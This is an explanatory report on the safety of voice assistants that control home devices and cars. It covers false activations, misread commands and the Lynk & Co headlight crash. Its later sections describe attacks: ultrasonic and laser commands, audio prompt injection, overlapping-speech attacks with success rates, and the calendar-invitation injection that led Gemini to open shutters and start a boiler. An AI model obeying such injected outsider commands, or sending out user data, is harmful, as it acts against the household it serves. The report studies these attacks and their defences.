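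Retailers and lawmakers have reacted more strongly to these toys than to mistakes in device control. Ulanoff (2026) wrote in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that on 3 December 2026 Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing the kind of checks it might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* describes the EU's AI Act as banning "voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children". The actual ban covers only AI that manipulates people or exploits their age in ways likely to cause significant harm, so a toy that answers a question carelessly may escape it. Still, the Act prohibits some things a toy might say to a child, while it probably doesn't even class an assistant that runs a heater for comfort as high-risk.

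### Are action errors always worse?

Action errors are not always more serious than informational errors, even though a device acts without anyone having to believe anything. Wrong advice about a blood thinner can kill someone, while a lamp that comes on in the wrong room is a trivial error.

Taking human judgement out of the chain makes an error more likely to have its full effect, but it does not change how bad that effect is. When an assistant switches the wrong lamp, the error takes effect every time but kills nobody. Wrong advice about a dose can kill even if most listeners ignore it. If one listener in fifty followed the advice, and the dose killed one in ten of those who took it, judgement would stop 98 per cent of the errors and the advice would still kill one person for every 500 who heard it.

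A narrower and more plausible claim is that an action error is worse than an informational error with the same physical result. When an assistant wrongly says it is safe to run a heater beside a curtain, the listener has a chance to disagree, which they don't get if the assistant simply turns the heater on.

Even this has exceptions, because connected devices limit an assistant to a short list of actions, and a person following bad advice can do things that are not on it. No device in Livdahl's home could have put a coin across the prongs of a plug. Some heaters have a mechanical switch that cuts the power when they tip over. An assistant cannot override that switch with a command, but it could tell someone to tape it down.

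### How circumstances change the stakes

The same action can also be trivial in one home and deadly in another. For example, an assistant might mishear a conversation and turn on a plug-in heater in the spare room.

In the first home, the heater stands on a tiled floor with nothing near it. The owner, who is reading in the next room, hears the fan start and tells the assistant to turn the heater off. The mistake costs a few cents in electricity.

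A family has left its second home for the weekend, with wet towels hanging on a rack in front of the heater. The towels dry and keep getting hotter. Unless the heater shuts itself off, they may catch fire, which in a block of flats would also put the neighbours at risk.

In a third case, a baby is asleep in the room with the door closed. Nothing is close enough to the heater to burn, but the room keeps warming up, and a baby cannot take off a blanket or leave. The parents are downstairs and believe the heater is off, so they have little reason to check.

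An action error can also cause harm by leaving a needed device off. Suppose that on a freezing night, an 85-year-old man who has trouble getting out of bed asks for the heater, and the assistant turns on the one in the living room. This mix-up between two devices, though technically minor, may leave him in a cold bedroom for hours. A rule that made the assistant refuse whenever it was unsure would not help, because the bedroom heater would still be off.

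The heater receives the same command in the first three homes, and that command mentions neither towels nor a baby. An assistant with access to motion sensors might detect that a house is empty, but it is unlikely to detect what someone hung on a rack that morning. The stakes can therefore change from day to day even if the assistant, the heater and the command stay the same.

Sorting devices into sensitive and ordinary ones helps a company only to a limited extent, because the risk can depend on the circumstances. A lock is nearly always sensitive. A lamp is nearly always ordinary, but turning off the light on a staircase can cause a fall if someone is carrying a child down it. A heater can belong in either group depending on the day.

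The danger of an answer also depends on the user's circumstances. In the study by Bickmore and colleagues, one participant had to find out whether ginseng was safe to take with Coumadin, a blood thinner. Alexa correctly defined both but could not answer a further question, and the participant concluded that the combination was safe. The judges rated this as potentially fatal. The same definitions would be harmless to someone who took neither.

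A person who asks for advice can mention the circumstances that matter, although participants in that study often forgot to. When an assistant acts without a request, users don't have that chance beforehand. The family with the towels on the rack, for example, had no occasion to tell the assistant about them.

The distinction between the two kinds of error is therefore most useful for deciding where to put a safeguard. Anything that makes the listener hesitate, such as a clear warning or an adult in the room, can help against bad advice. A safeguard against an unwanted device action has to work before the assistant sends the command or inside the device, unless someone notices in time.

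Whether action errors or informational errors are worse depends on the home. A household that has connected only lamps probably has more to fear from informational errors than from action errors. Connecting one heater can reverse that, depending on who is at home and what is next to the heater.

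## Misheard and misread requests

A voice assistant can turn on a heater when nobody asked it to, even without an attacker. It may activate when nobody addressed it, mishear the request, pick the wrong device, or apply the request to more devices than the person meant. These faults have different causes, and correcting one does little about the others. For example, even a perfect transcript does not show which of two heaters the person meant.

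### Why speakers wake by mistake

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) gained full access to the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo and worked out how it recognised its wake word. The software scored sounds from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.57, the speaker lit up and began sending audio to Amazon. If it was between 0.1 and 0.57, the speaker registered a near miss and sent nothing.

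No threshold perfectly separates the wake word from other sounds. Someone who calls "Alexa" from the next room while the dishwasher is running may get a lower score than a television character who says "a lesson" right beside the speaker. Raising the threshold prevents some false activations but makes the speaker miss more real requests. The Echo lowered its threshold to 0.43 while it was playing music or in a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to pick out then.

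Makers have reasons to prefer a speaker that wakes too easily over one that misses requests. People often don't notice a false activation, but they notice every time the assistant fails to respond. The missed request may also be important, as when someone who can't get out of bed asks it to turn on the heating.

Since 2017, Amazon's servers have also rechecked the recording for the wake word with a more powerful program than the speaker can run. If they don't find it, they signal the Echo to stop, and the light goes out after a second or two. Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft did the same. In April 2020, Google began letting customers adjust how easily their speakers wake.

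### False activations in the laboratory

Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. They played 13 samples of English audio, each 24 hours long. Five came from television series, four from newscasts, and four from collections of recorded speech that researchers use to train and test speech recognition. A light sensor on each smart speaker detected when the speaker activated.

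The team played every sample twice, then replayed each suspicious passage ten times to confirm that it woke the speaker. Two reviewers threw out cases in which somebody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander". These counts remained for the English-language assistants:

| Wake word | False activations in 312 hours of audio |
|---|---|
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 197 |
| Alexa (Amazon) | 99 |
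| Computer (Amazon) | 77 |
| Amazon (Amazon) | 57 |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 16 |
| Hey Siri (Apple) | 8 |

The paper's detailed breakdown has slightly higher totals for most wake words, including 67 for "Amazon" and 23 for Google, but the ranking is the same. Many of the sounds that triggered the assistants resembled the wake word, such as "commuter" for "Computer", "OK, cool" for "OK Google" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Six hours of pure noise caused no activations, though a car horn in *The Simpsons* triggered Alexa.

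"Alexa" produced about one false activation for every three hours of audio. For most wake words, the servers rejected roughly half of the false activations. Cortana's speaker had the most, at 197, but Microsoft's servers rejected all but 8, so it was also one of the least likely to stay active.

In 24 hours of dinner party recordings, the sample closest to ordinary home life, "Alexa" had one false activation, Google seven and "Amazon" ten. The guests spoke less than actors or newsreaders do, which helps explain the low numbers. A home where the television is on all evening would presumably have more false activations.

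Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, ran a similar experiment at Northeastern University in Boston and Imperial College London. They played 134 hours of Netflix series, containing more than a million words, to seven speakers in the United States and six of the same models in Britain. They did this twice in each country, and a camera recorded when the speakers lit up.

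The highest observed rate was 0.95 false activations an hour. Across all the series, even the worst speaker in the American laboratory, a Harman Kardon model with Cortana, had only 54 false activations, or about one every two and a half hours. Most were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture a whole command.

The two teams got different results on how often the mistakes repeat. Dubois and colleagues found that most false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the times the audio was played. The Bochum team found that about three-quarters of false activations on Amazon and Google speakers occurred in at least four of ten replays. Part of the difference is probably because the Bochum team had already dropped any passage that failed to wake the speaker again. Mistakes that rarely repeat are hard for owners to report and for engineers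 to reproduce.

Both studies are out of date, because they tested assistants that Amazon and Google have since rebuilt. They also measured only whether a speaker activated, not whether it then did anything. Some evidently did, since the Bochum team regularly played each speaker its wake word followed by "stop", partly to end any music or jokes that a false activation had started.

### Overheard remarks and language models

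A false activation changes nothing in the home unless the assistant also treats the next words as a command. When assistants recognized only fixed commands, most overheard conversation matched none of them, but an assistant built on a language model can act on a passing remark. If the man whose Alexa+ turned on the bathroom fan had instead mentioned the damp to his wife, and the speaker had activated by mistake, the fan could still have come on. Unwanted device actions may therefore increase even if false activations become rarer.

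Suppose that the servers fail to catch one false activation a day in each home, and that one in a thousand of these is immediately followed by words the assistant can act on. A household would then see an unwanted action about once every three years, and 100 million households would see 100,000 a day. Both rates are guesses, and neither laboratory measured the second.

In April 2026, Google also gave Gemini for Home a new version of Continued Conversation, an optional feature that keeps the microphone active for a few seconds after each answer so that people can ask a follow-up question without saying "Hey Google" again. Google (2026) said in its release notes that Gemini had become better at telling commands from household chatter. During those few seconds, Gemini has to make that distinction without a wake word. If someone asks for a timer and then says to a child "it's freezing in here",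 Gemini has to recognise that the remark was for the child.

In June, Google said Gemini had become better at filtering out accidental triggers and ignoring background speech (McNeal, 2026, *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*). An update at the end of September helped it hear commands in noisy rooms, according to Oberoi (2026, *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms*). Google was thus trying to reduce both unwanted responses and missed requests, although reducing one can increase the other.

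Schenck (2026) reports in *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* that on 29 October Google announced a fix for speakers that said "sorry, I didn't understand" when nobody had spoken to them. This is about the most harmless result of a false activation, because the assistant found no command to carry out. Google did not say how often this happened, or how often Gemini had found a command in speech that wasn't meant for it. Its announcements show which faults it was working on in 2026, but they can't replace measurements like those from Bochum.

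### Hearing the wrong words

Once the assistant is activated, speech recognition converts the audio to text. It weighs how well each possible text fits the sound against how likely people are to say it. After "turn off the", for example, it will choose "lights" over "lice" even if the sound is ambiguous. Usually this helps, but it can turn unclear speech into a familiar command that nobody gave. Speech recognition makes the most mistakes on unusual names and words, and its error rates differ between groups of speakers.

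The assistant can also miss the end of a request, since it has to decide when the person has finished talking. If someone pauses after "turn on the heater" and then adds "for ten minutes", an assistant that stops listening at the pause has a valid command with no time limit. According to Google's notes for March and April 2026, Gemini now cuts people off less often, partly because it accounts for how fast they speak.

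### The Portland recording

In May 2018, a family in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Echo had recorded a private conversation and sent it to a man in Seattle who worked for the husband. The man called because he thought someone had hacked their device. He told them he had received an audio file of them talking about hardwood floors, ABC13's *Amazon* (2018) reported.

Nobody had hacked it. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* quotes Amazon's explanation, according to which the Echo made four mistakes in a row:

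1. It took a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and woke.
2. It took what followed for a request to send a message. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. It took more of the conversation for a name in the family's contact list. Alexa said the name and asked, "right?"
4. It took something else in the conversation for "right" and sent the recording.

Sending a message doesn't control a physical device, but a request to unlock a door could go through the same steps. Alexa's last question was a *second check*, a spoken confirmation or PIN that an assistant requires before it acts. The check failed because Alexa used the same microphone and speech recognition to hear the answer, and these had already gone wrong three times. People also often say "right" in conversation, so it was a poor choice of confirmation word.

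The couple evidently did not notice either question, perhaps because they were talking over the speaker or were too far away. A spoken confirmation works only if someone hears it, and people who don't know the assistant is active have no reason to listen for one.

Amazon called the string of events unlikely and said it was looking for ways to make it even less likely. The four mistakes were not independent, because the conversation that woke the Echo was still going on when Alexa asked its questions, and each question gave the device another chance to mishear. After "To whom?", the device was also matching what it heard to a short list of names, which made a false match easier. If each mistake had a one in a hundred chance, all four would therefore happen together more often than the one time in 100 million expected of independent mistakes.

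Rare events also happen regularly when enough devices are in use. According to Schönherr and colleagues, Amazon reported in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. If a chain like this had a one in a billion chance of happening on any given device each day, it would happen about once every ten days across 100 million devices.

Engadget's *Amazon Echo recorded a conversation and sent it to a random contact* (2018) reports that Amazon offered to switch off the family's Alexa communications so they could keep using it to control their home, but they wanted a full refund. The change would have stopped their Echo from sending another recording, but the Echo could still have woken by mistake and mistaken speech for a command to one of the devices it controlled.

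### The wrong device, or too many

An assistant that hears every word correctly can still pick the wrong device from the household's list. People write much of this list themselves, without the assistant in mind. Gemini, for instance, could skip a lamp called "Table Glow" when asked to turn on the lights, because the lamp's name did not contain the word "light". In March 2026, Google announced that Gemini now also used the manufacturer's description of the device. Later that month, it said Gemini had become much better at telling a "lamp" from a "light".

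When a voice assistant picks the wrong device, the one the person wanted stays as it was and another one changes. Someone sitting in the dark will notice that the lamp has not come on, but may not notice what came on instead, particularly if it is in another room.

An assistant can also apply a request to too many devices. Before an update in March 2026, Gemini could respond to a command for a whole room by targeting every device in it, according to Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements*. In Google's example, "turn off the kitchen" now affects only the lights. The update also limited "turn off all lights" to the current home for people with more than one, so the command could apparently reach a second home before.

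People say "the kitchen" or "all the lights" without listing exceptions because another person would infer them. Someone asked to "turn off the kitchen" would know to leave the freezer on, but an assistant that takes the phrase literally might cut power to a freezer on a smart plug. The lights would go out as expected, so the person might not discover the mistake until the food had thawed.

A misheard or misread request can now affect more kinds of devices than before. The update that improved Gemini's handling of lamps and lights also let people ask it to preheat a smart oven.

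### The crash of a Lynk & Co Z20

A voice assistant in China caused a car crash by applying a request too broadly. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, reported that a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, was travelling at high speed on an unlit highway on 25 February 2026 when someone inside asked the assistant to turn off the reading lights. The assistant turned off all the lights, including the headlights. The driver could not get the headlights back on in time and hit the guardrail.

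The driver tried to restore the headlights by voice, but the assistant answered that the "operation could not be completed", according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres a second, so during a five-second request and reply it covers about 140 metres of road, which the driver in this case could not see.

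The crash is better documented than most incidents of this kind. In *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, Ismail (2026) cites a dashcam video and a post in which a Lynk & Co executive confirmed what happened. The people in the car seem to be talking normally just after the impact, and Internet Info Agency reported no injuries.

Reports differ on whether the incident happened in the early hours or in the evening, and on whether the driver or a passenger gave the command. They also differ on the command's wording, which matters more. Internet Info Agency quoted it as "Turn off the reading light" in one report and gave it as "turn off all reading lights" in another, which the car took as "turn off all vehicle lights".

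If the request contained the word "all", the assistant may have misheard the request and missed the word "reading". If it transcribed the request correctly and still included the headlights, it misinterpreted the request. InsideEVs and most other reports describe a misinterpretation, but only the transcript in the car's log could show which happened.

### The missing limit

Whichever it was, the car could have refused to switch off its headlights on a dark highway. Owners of other cars quickly tried similar commands, and the results varied by brand. Internet Info Agency collected some of them:

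| Car | Request to switch off the lights while driving |
|---|---|
| Zeekr models | Obeyed "turn off all lights" |
| Deepal S05 | Obeyed "turn off all lights" |
| XPeng | Obeyed only through a shortcut that the owner had set up |
| Tesla | Told the driver to park first |
| Xiaomi | Refused unless the car was in Park |

The Zeekr and Deepal tests are useful because the cars recognized the command correctly. The owners said "turn off all lights", and the cars did. Better speech recognition would not have helped, and it is debatable whether the cars misinterpreted the words. They lacked a rule against turning off the lights at speed.

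Ismail adds that the cars mostly blocked requests that named the headlights, while vague requests about "all" lights got through on some models. This suggests that the makers had foreseen the danger but tied the block to particular wordings. To make such a block reliable, they would have to anticipate everything people might say and every way the assistant might misread it. An *interlock* is a limit built into the device that blocks a dangerous action whatever command arrives. An interlock on the headlights would only need to detect that they are about to go out while the car is moving.

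Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) describes the check that some makers had added. When asked to switch off the lights, the system considers the car's speed and whether it is dark, then refuses or asks for confirmation. Gasgoo says this is not technically difficult, and that some cars lack it because customers complain when a car fails to understand them but seldom praise one for refusing a dangerous request. Other Lynk & Co models already refused to switch off the lights in Drive, but the company had not applied this solution to the Z20.

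The crash counts against several premises of the argument that device control is low-stakes. Switching off a light is about the smallest action an assistant can take and is nearly always harmless. The driver noticed the mistake at once but could not undo it by voice, and the car did not refuse the command. The protections meant to back one another up all failed within seconds because the makers had routed both the mistaken command and the attempt to correct it through the same voice system.

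### What Lynk & Co and the regulators did

The day after the crash, Mu Jun, the deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, apologised on Weibo. He said the company had already sent out a software update that let drivers switch off the headlights only by hand while the car was moving, according to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026). This limit, which the car had lacked, protects drivers even if the assistant misreads a request about reading lights in the same way again.

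The company fixed the fault quickly, within about a day, but could have known about it earlier. Owners told Gasgoo that they had noticed the flaw long before the crash and had worked around it by pulling the high-beam lever and holding it until the lights came back. This manual method restored some light, but a driver who had never heard of it was unlikely to discover it in the dark.

Lawyer Lei Wen told Gasgoo that under China's Civil Code, the owner could seek compensation from both the manufacturer and the seller if the fault counts as a product defect. Lei thought the manufacturer's liability might be smaller if the manual explained the controls properly. The EU's new liability rules are stricter on this point, since a warning in the manual does not make an unsafe product safe.

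Zhang Xiang, who heads an association of intelligent-vehicle engineers, told Global Times that the incident reflected a stage in the development of smart cars, not a failure of product quality. This is hard to accept because other models from the same company refused the command. Zhang also called for clearer national standards and expected voice recognition in cars to take another five to ten years or longer to mature. That is a good reason not to let it switch off headlights until then.

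Lynk & Co had not formally recalled the car by early March, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). Some experts wanted a recall for transparency. An update can repair the cars just as well, but a recall also puts the defect on public record, where other carmakers and future buyers can find it.

Chinese regulators had begun to address part of the problem before the crash. In February 2025, two authorities issued a notice on recalls and software updates for connected cars that requires companies to register their updates. On 12 February 2026, 13 days before the crash, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft standard that would require physical buttons for some essential functions and ban gear shifting by touchscreen alone. If the final list includes headlights, drivers will have a quicker way to turn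 them back on, but a voice assistant could still turn them off, so carmakers would still need a limit like the one Lynk & Co added.

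## Commands that come from outside the household

Outsiders have been setting off home assistants since at least 2017, at first by accident or as a stunt. Researchers have since done it with sounds that people do not notice and with text that nobody reads aloud. The argument that device control is low-stakes depends on everyone an assistant obeys being entitled to control the device, as the people in the Lynk & Co were entitled to control its lights.

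### Television and advertising

In January 2017, the San Diego station CW6 ran a story about a six-year-old girl in Texas who had ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her parents' Echo. The presenter Jim Patton then remarked that he loved the little girl saying "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". According to the BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, his remark reportedly activated Echo speakers in some viewers' homes, which tried to order dollhouses. Fortune (2017) cited the station as saying the speakers did place orders. It is unclear whether any orders went through.

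Patton wasn't asking for anything, but his remark differs from a real command by little more than the ending of "ordered", which a smart speaker can easily miss. This would have been an ordinary false activation in one home, but because he said it on television, it reached every Echo near a set tuned to the station at once. That also counts against the premise that mistakes in different homes are unrelated.

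Burger King did the same thing deliberately that April. A 15-second advertisement ended with Google's wake word and a question about the Whopper, and Google Home speakers near the television began reading out the Wikipedia article on the burger. Fortune (2017) reported that the company had recently replaced the article's text with advertising copy. Other people then added rat and toenail clippings to the article's list of ingredients.

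The advertisement is an example of *audio command injection*, in which an assistant treats sound from a source other than the user as a command. According to E-Commerce Times, Google changed its servers within about three hours so that the speakers still woke to the advertisement but no longer answered it. Burger King aired slightly different versions the same evening, and these worked because Google had blocked only a particular recording.

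Neither incident changed anything physical in a home, and nobody seems to have broadcast a command to turn on heaters. But a family that buys a smart speaker has not agreed to let advertisers give it commands, so the moral argument that buyers accept the risks fails even in these cases.

### Why a microphone cannot tell who is entitled to speak

Only someone inside the house can press a wall switch, a safeguard people rarely notice. A voice assistant can respond to any command its microphone picks up, including one from a visitor at the letterbox, a neighbour at an open window or the television.

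A microphone picks up the speaker's words and some characteristics of the voice, but not whether the speaker has permission to give the command. Permission depends on arrangements between people. A babysitter might be allowed to turn on the heating this evening but not to unlock the front door next week, although the voice is the same. The wake word offers no protection, since everyone knows it.

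An assistant can compare a voice with stored samples from the household. This check would probably have blocked both the presenter and the actor in the advertisement, but it would also block guests unless the household made an exception for them. A recording of a family member or an AI imitation of their voice can pass the check. A match also shows only who spoke, not whether that person is allowed to give the command. Parents may not want their child to start the oven, even if the child's voice matches a stored sample.

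### Commands that people do not notice

Patton's viewers could hear what had activated their speakers, but security researchers have spent a decade looking for commands that people would not notice or understand.

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues distorted spoken commands until many listeners heard only noise, while phones a few metres away still recognised them. However, people could hear that something was playing, and background noise made the attack less reliable. The commands that were hardest for people to understand also required detailed knowledge of the speech recognition program, which attackers usually lack for commercial assistants.

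In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues sent voice commands as ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear but which the electronics in many microphones turn back into ordinary speech. The attack worked on Siri, Google's assistant, Alexa and several others, and on the navigation system of an Audi. The attacker's equipment had to be within about 1.75 metres of the device.

Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues found in *Light Commands* (2019) that the microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to a flickering laser beam as well as to sound. They used a laser to send silent commands to some speakers from 110 metres away, and it also worked through a closed window. The attack needed a clear line of sight and careful aim at the microphone, and anyone in the room could notice the speaker light up or hear it reply.

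In *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022), Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella made an Echo carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker. The attacker first needed a way to play audio on the device, such as a brief Bluetooth connection from nearby. If Alexa asked for confirmation, the recording could include a "yes". Amazon released fixes after the researchers reported the problem.

Loynds (2026) concludes in *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* that most known attacks on Alexa devices need physical access or rely on flaws that Amazon has already fixed. That is reassuring about the older attacks, which exploited weaknesses in microphones and speech recognition. But language models have added another weakness, because an assistant that understands loosely worded, noisy or foreign speech can also understand an outsider's command in more forms.

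### Commands that overlap the user's speech

The earlier attacks mostly assumed a quiet room and a device that nobody was talking to. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an outsider's command plays while someone is talking to an assistant. The assistant is already awake, so the outsider does not have to wake it.

The researchers generated 2,160 samples covering eight kinds of task, from controlling a home to managing money. They disguised the outsider's command in ten ways. Some versions were inaudible, some sounded like noise, and the rest were speech that the user might not follow, such as speech in a foreign language. The researchers then tested 11 AI models that accept sound directly, acting as an attacker who knows nothing about the assistant's internal workings.

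The outsider's command succeeded 49.37 per cent of the time on average across the models and disguises. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate (69.10 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest (26.95 per cent). Success varied even more by disguise than by model. Ultrasonic commands succeeded 81.55 per cent of the time and foreign-language commands 72.36 per cent, but whispered commands succeeded only 5.77 per cent of the time.

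These figures come from a simulation. The researchers combined the two voices on a computer and gave the result to the models, which had access to imitation tools. A success meant that a model had chosen the tool the outsider wanted, with another AI model helping to judge the outcome. No door opened, and the real version of an assistant might have asked for confirmation first. The researchers also ran smaller tests with sound played through the air:

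| Test | How the command reached the assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 11 models | Mixed into the recording by computer | 49.37 per cent success on average |
| Effect of direction | Played from half a metre away | Average success fell from 69 per cent head-on to 28 per cent from the side |
| Foreign-language commands, three models | Played from two to five metres away | Worked in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance |
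| 20 volunteers using a Doubao AI phone | Played while they spoke to the phone | Inaudible commands succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and few people noticed them |

In one case, the phone texted the user's live location to the attacker. The Doubao phone is a commercial product, so the danger exists outside simulations. But the volunteers all came from the researchers' laboratory, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that smart speakers still need testing. A speaker across the room, with several microphones and its own noise filtering, may be easier or harder to fool than a phone in someone's hand.

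Flash-Lite had the lowest rate but was not necessarily the most secure model. Without any interference, it carried out only 42 per cent of the users' own requests, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and it probably missed many of the outsiders' commands for the same reason. Google has since released Gemini 4, and the study does not show whether better models can distinguish the two voices or only understand both better.

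The attacks also disrupted the users' own requests, which a user could notice. The models fulfilled 75.95 per cent of these requests under normal conditions but only 25.22 per cent during an attack. Someone who asks for the weather and gets no forecast may suspect a problem, although most people would blame the assistant and ask again.

### A defence and its false alarms

Telling a model in advance to ignore other people's commands helped only a little, because the model still receives the two voices as one recording. Liu and colleagues therefore built a defence that first splits the recording into separate voices and checks whether the quieter one belongs to a different person. If so, it transcribes that voice to see whether the words could be a command. It blocks the request only if all three steps point to an attack.

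The defence cut the success rate of one type of high-pitched command from 70.55 to 2.32 per cent, but DolphinAttack-style ultrasonic commands still succeeded 33.95 per cent of the time and foreign-language commands 29 per cent. It is also weaker against a recording or good imitation of the user's voice, because the two voices then seem to belong to the same person.

To count false alarms, the researchers added background noise to 200 harmless requests in each of six settings:

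| Background | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| Station | 0 per cent |
| Street traffic | 0.5 per cent |
| Bus | 1 per cent |
| Park | 1.5 per cent |
| Cafeteria | 14 per cent |
| Small meeting with several people talking | 35 per cent |

A kitchen at dinnertime is probably more like the cafeteria or the meeting than the park. A family that makes 20 requests a day would have about three blocked at the cafeteria's rate and about seven at the meeting's rate. The assistant could ask the user to confirm a request instead of blocking it, but people who have to confirm several ordinary requests a day may start saying yes without listening.

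Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem if attacks are very rare. If an outsider interferes with one request in a million, a defence that wrongly stops one harmless request in 200 would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every real attack. It would make more sense to use such a defence only for actions such as unlocking a door, where a needless question is a minor nuisance compared with the possible harm.

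The defence would probably not have helped in San Diego either. It checks for a second voice behind the user's, and in many of those living rooms the presenter's may have been the only voice near the Echo.

### Instructions inside a recording

An outsider can also hide a command in audio the user gives the assistant on purpose. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings altered so slightly that the changes resemble a natural echo. The scenarios include a meeting recording the user wants transcribed and music the user wants identified.

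The researchers tested 13 models and tried to produce six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing to answer to misusing tools. Average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 per cent, even though the attacker did not know what the user would ask. An attacker could therefore practically use the method in something like a popular video, which many people might play to their assistants with different questions.

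The attacker must know the model's internal structure and settings, which is a demanding requirement. Many developers publish these, but Google does not for Gemini. Secrecy protects a model only partly, because some companies sell one model and publish a close relative of it. Chen and colleagues also induced commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft to run searches, download files and e-mail the user's information to someone else.

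None of these actions involved a home device, and in these scenarios the assistant receives the altered audio as material to analyse, not as a voice in the room. But if the assistant can also operate the home's locks, the same kind of manipulation could in principle lead it to unlock one.

### The calendar invitation

Chen and colleagues' attack is a form of *prompt injection*, in which an assistant follows instructions hidden in content it reads or hears as if the user had given them. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the outside content as parts of the same input. Developers can label the parts and train the model to treat the outside content only as information, but the model still has to interpret both parts and sometimes follows the hidden instructions.

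An outsider who sends commands as text needs no loudspeaker and can be far from the house. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Gemini through calendar invitations, e-mails and shared documents. In the best-known demonstration, the title of an invitation contained instructions. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, and it opened the apartment's windows when the user thanked it later in the conversation. Other invitations made it start the boiler or switch on the lights.

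The user had asked only about the calendar. Voice recognition would not have prevented this, because the request came from the right person. Google had separated the part of Gemini that reads the calendar from the part that controls the home, so neither could call the other directly. But the same central model directed both, and text from the calendar could influence what it did next.

The researchers ran the experiments on their own accounts, using the same Gemini that Google's customers had at the time. They controlled the home devices through the Gemini phone app, not a smart speaker. The attacker needed the victim's e-mail address, and the victim's calendar settings had to let the invitation through. Calendars are more likely to accept invitations from known senders, so a former partner or a colleague may be better placed than a stranger to carry out the attack.

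### Fourteen scenarios and their ratings

The windows, boiler and lights are three of 14 scenarios in the study. Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each by adapting a method that carmakers use for cybersecurity. They scored the possible impact on the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept the highest of the four scores. They combined that score with one for likelihood, then estimated how much a set of defences would lower the risk.

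| Risk without defences | Scenarios | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening the windows, streaming video of the user, stealing e-mails, a worm that spreads by e-mail | Medium |
| Very high | Phishing, stealing calendar details | Medium |
| High | Starting the boiler, switching the lights, locating the user, abusive language | Low |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Very low |
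| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

The paper reports that 73 per cent of threats were rated high or worse, but its list contains ten of 14, or 71 per cent. The difference may come from counting video streaming twice, since the researchers did it both by invitation and by e-mail. They did not carry out every scenario. For disinformation they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration, and they described the worm as something attackers could build from the e-mail theft.

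Under this method, "very likely" means that an attack is easy to carry out, based on things like the equipment, skill and preparation it takes, not that it happens often. Almost all the scenarios score high on likelihood because someone with a laptop and a computing degree could carry them out within a day. This is why switching off the lights can pose a "high" risk even though its impact is only moderate. The risk to a household also depends on how many people attempt these attacks.

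The paper describes opened windows, which could let in a burglar, while Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes smart shutters rolling up over four windows in a Tel Aviv apartment. Raised shutters expose the people inside but do not open the glass. The window scenario would still be rated critical under the researchers' method, because its top score was for the privacy risk that someone outside could photograph the residents.

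The ratings are the same for every home. Starting a boiler counts as a moderate safety problem and a minor expense, which seems right for a properly working boiler that shuts off when the water is hot enough. The study did not test a faulty boiler or a space heater.

### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025 and presented them in August, after Google had put defences in place. Nassi, Cohen and Yair published Google's full response on the study's website. In it, Google said it had broadly introduced confirmations for risky operations, including device control, and had improved its detection of suspicious links and malicious instructions. Google also said its staff had rerun the original attacks and many variations to check that the defences worked.

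Google described the attacks as "theoretical", although they moved real shutters. The improvement is probably real, but outsiders have only Google's account of the internal tests. The lower ratings in the table are estimates, because Nassi and colleagues assumed, without testing this, that an attacker would need months of work and expensive computers to get past a full set of defences.

While Google was still dealing with the consequences of the first route into Gemini, researchers at SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, found a second. Messages from apps such as WhatsApp could carry instructions to Gemini through a phone's notifications. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers told Google in August 2025 and that Google fixed the problem in mid-November. Removing unknown senders from a calendar would not have protected someone from this attack.

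Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". His team at Google collects new attacks, generates variations on them and uses these to retrain Gemini and the filters around it. Fixed rules, such as requiring confirmation or restricting which tools Gemini may use in sequence, can be updated faster than a model can be retrained.

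Some defences do not depend on recognising an attack. Nassi and colleagues suggest that an assistant that has read outside content should have to ask the user before operating anything. Under another proposal, the assistant works out its response twice, once with the outside content and once without it. For example, if it would open a window only after reading an invitation, it asks the user first.

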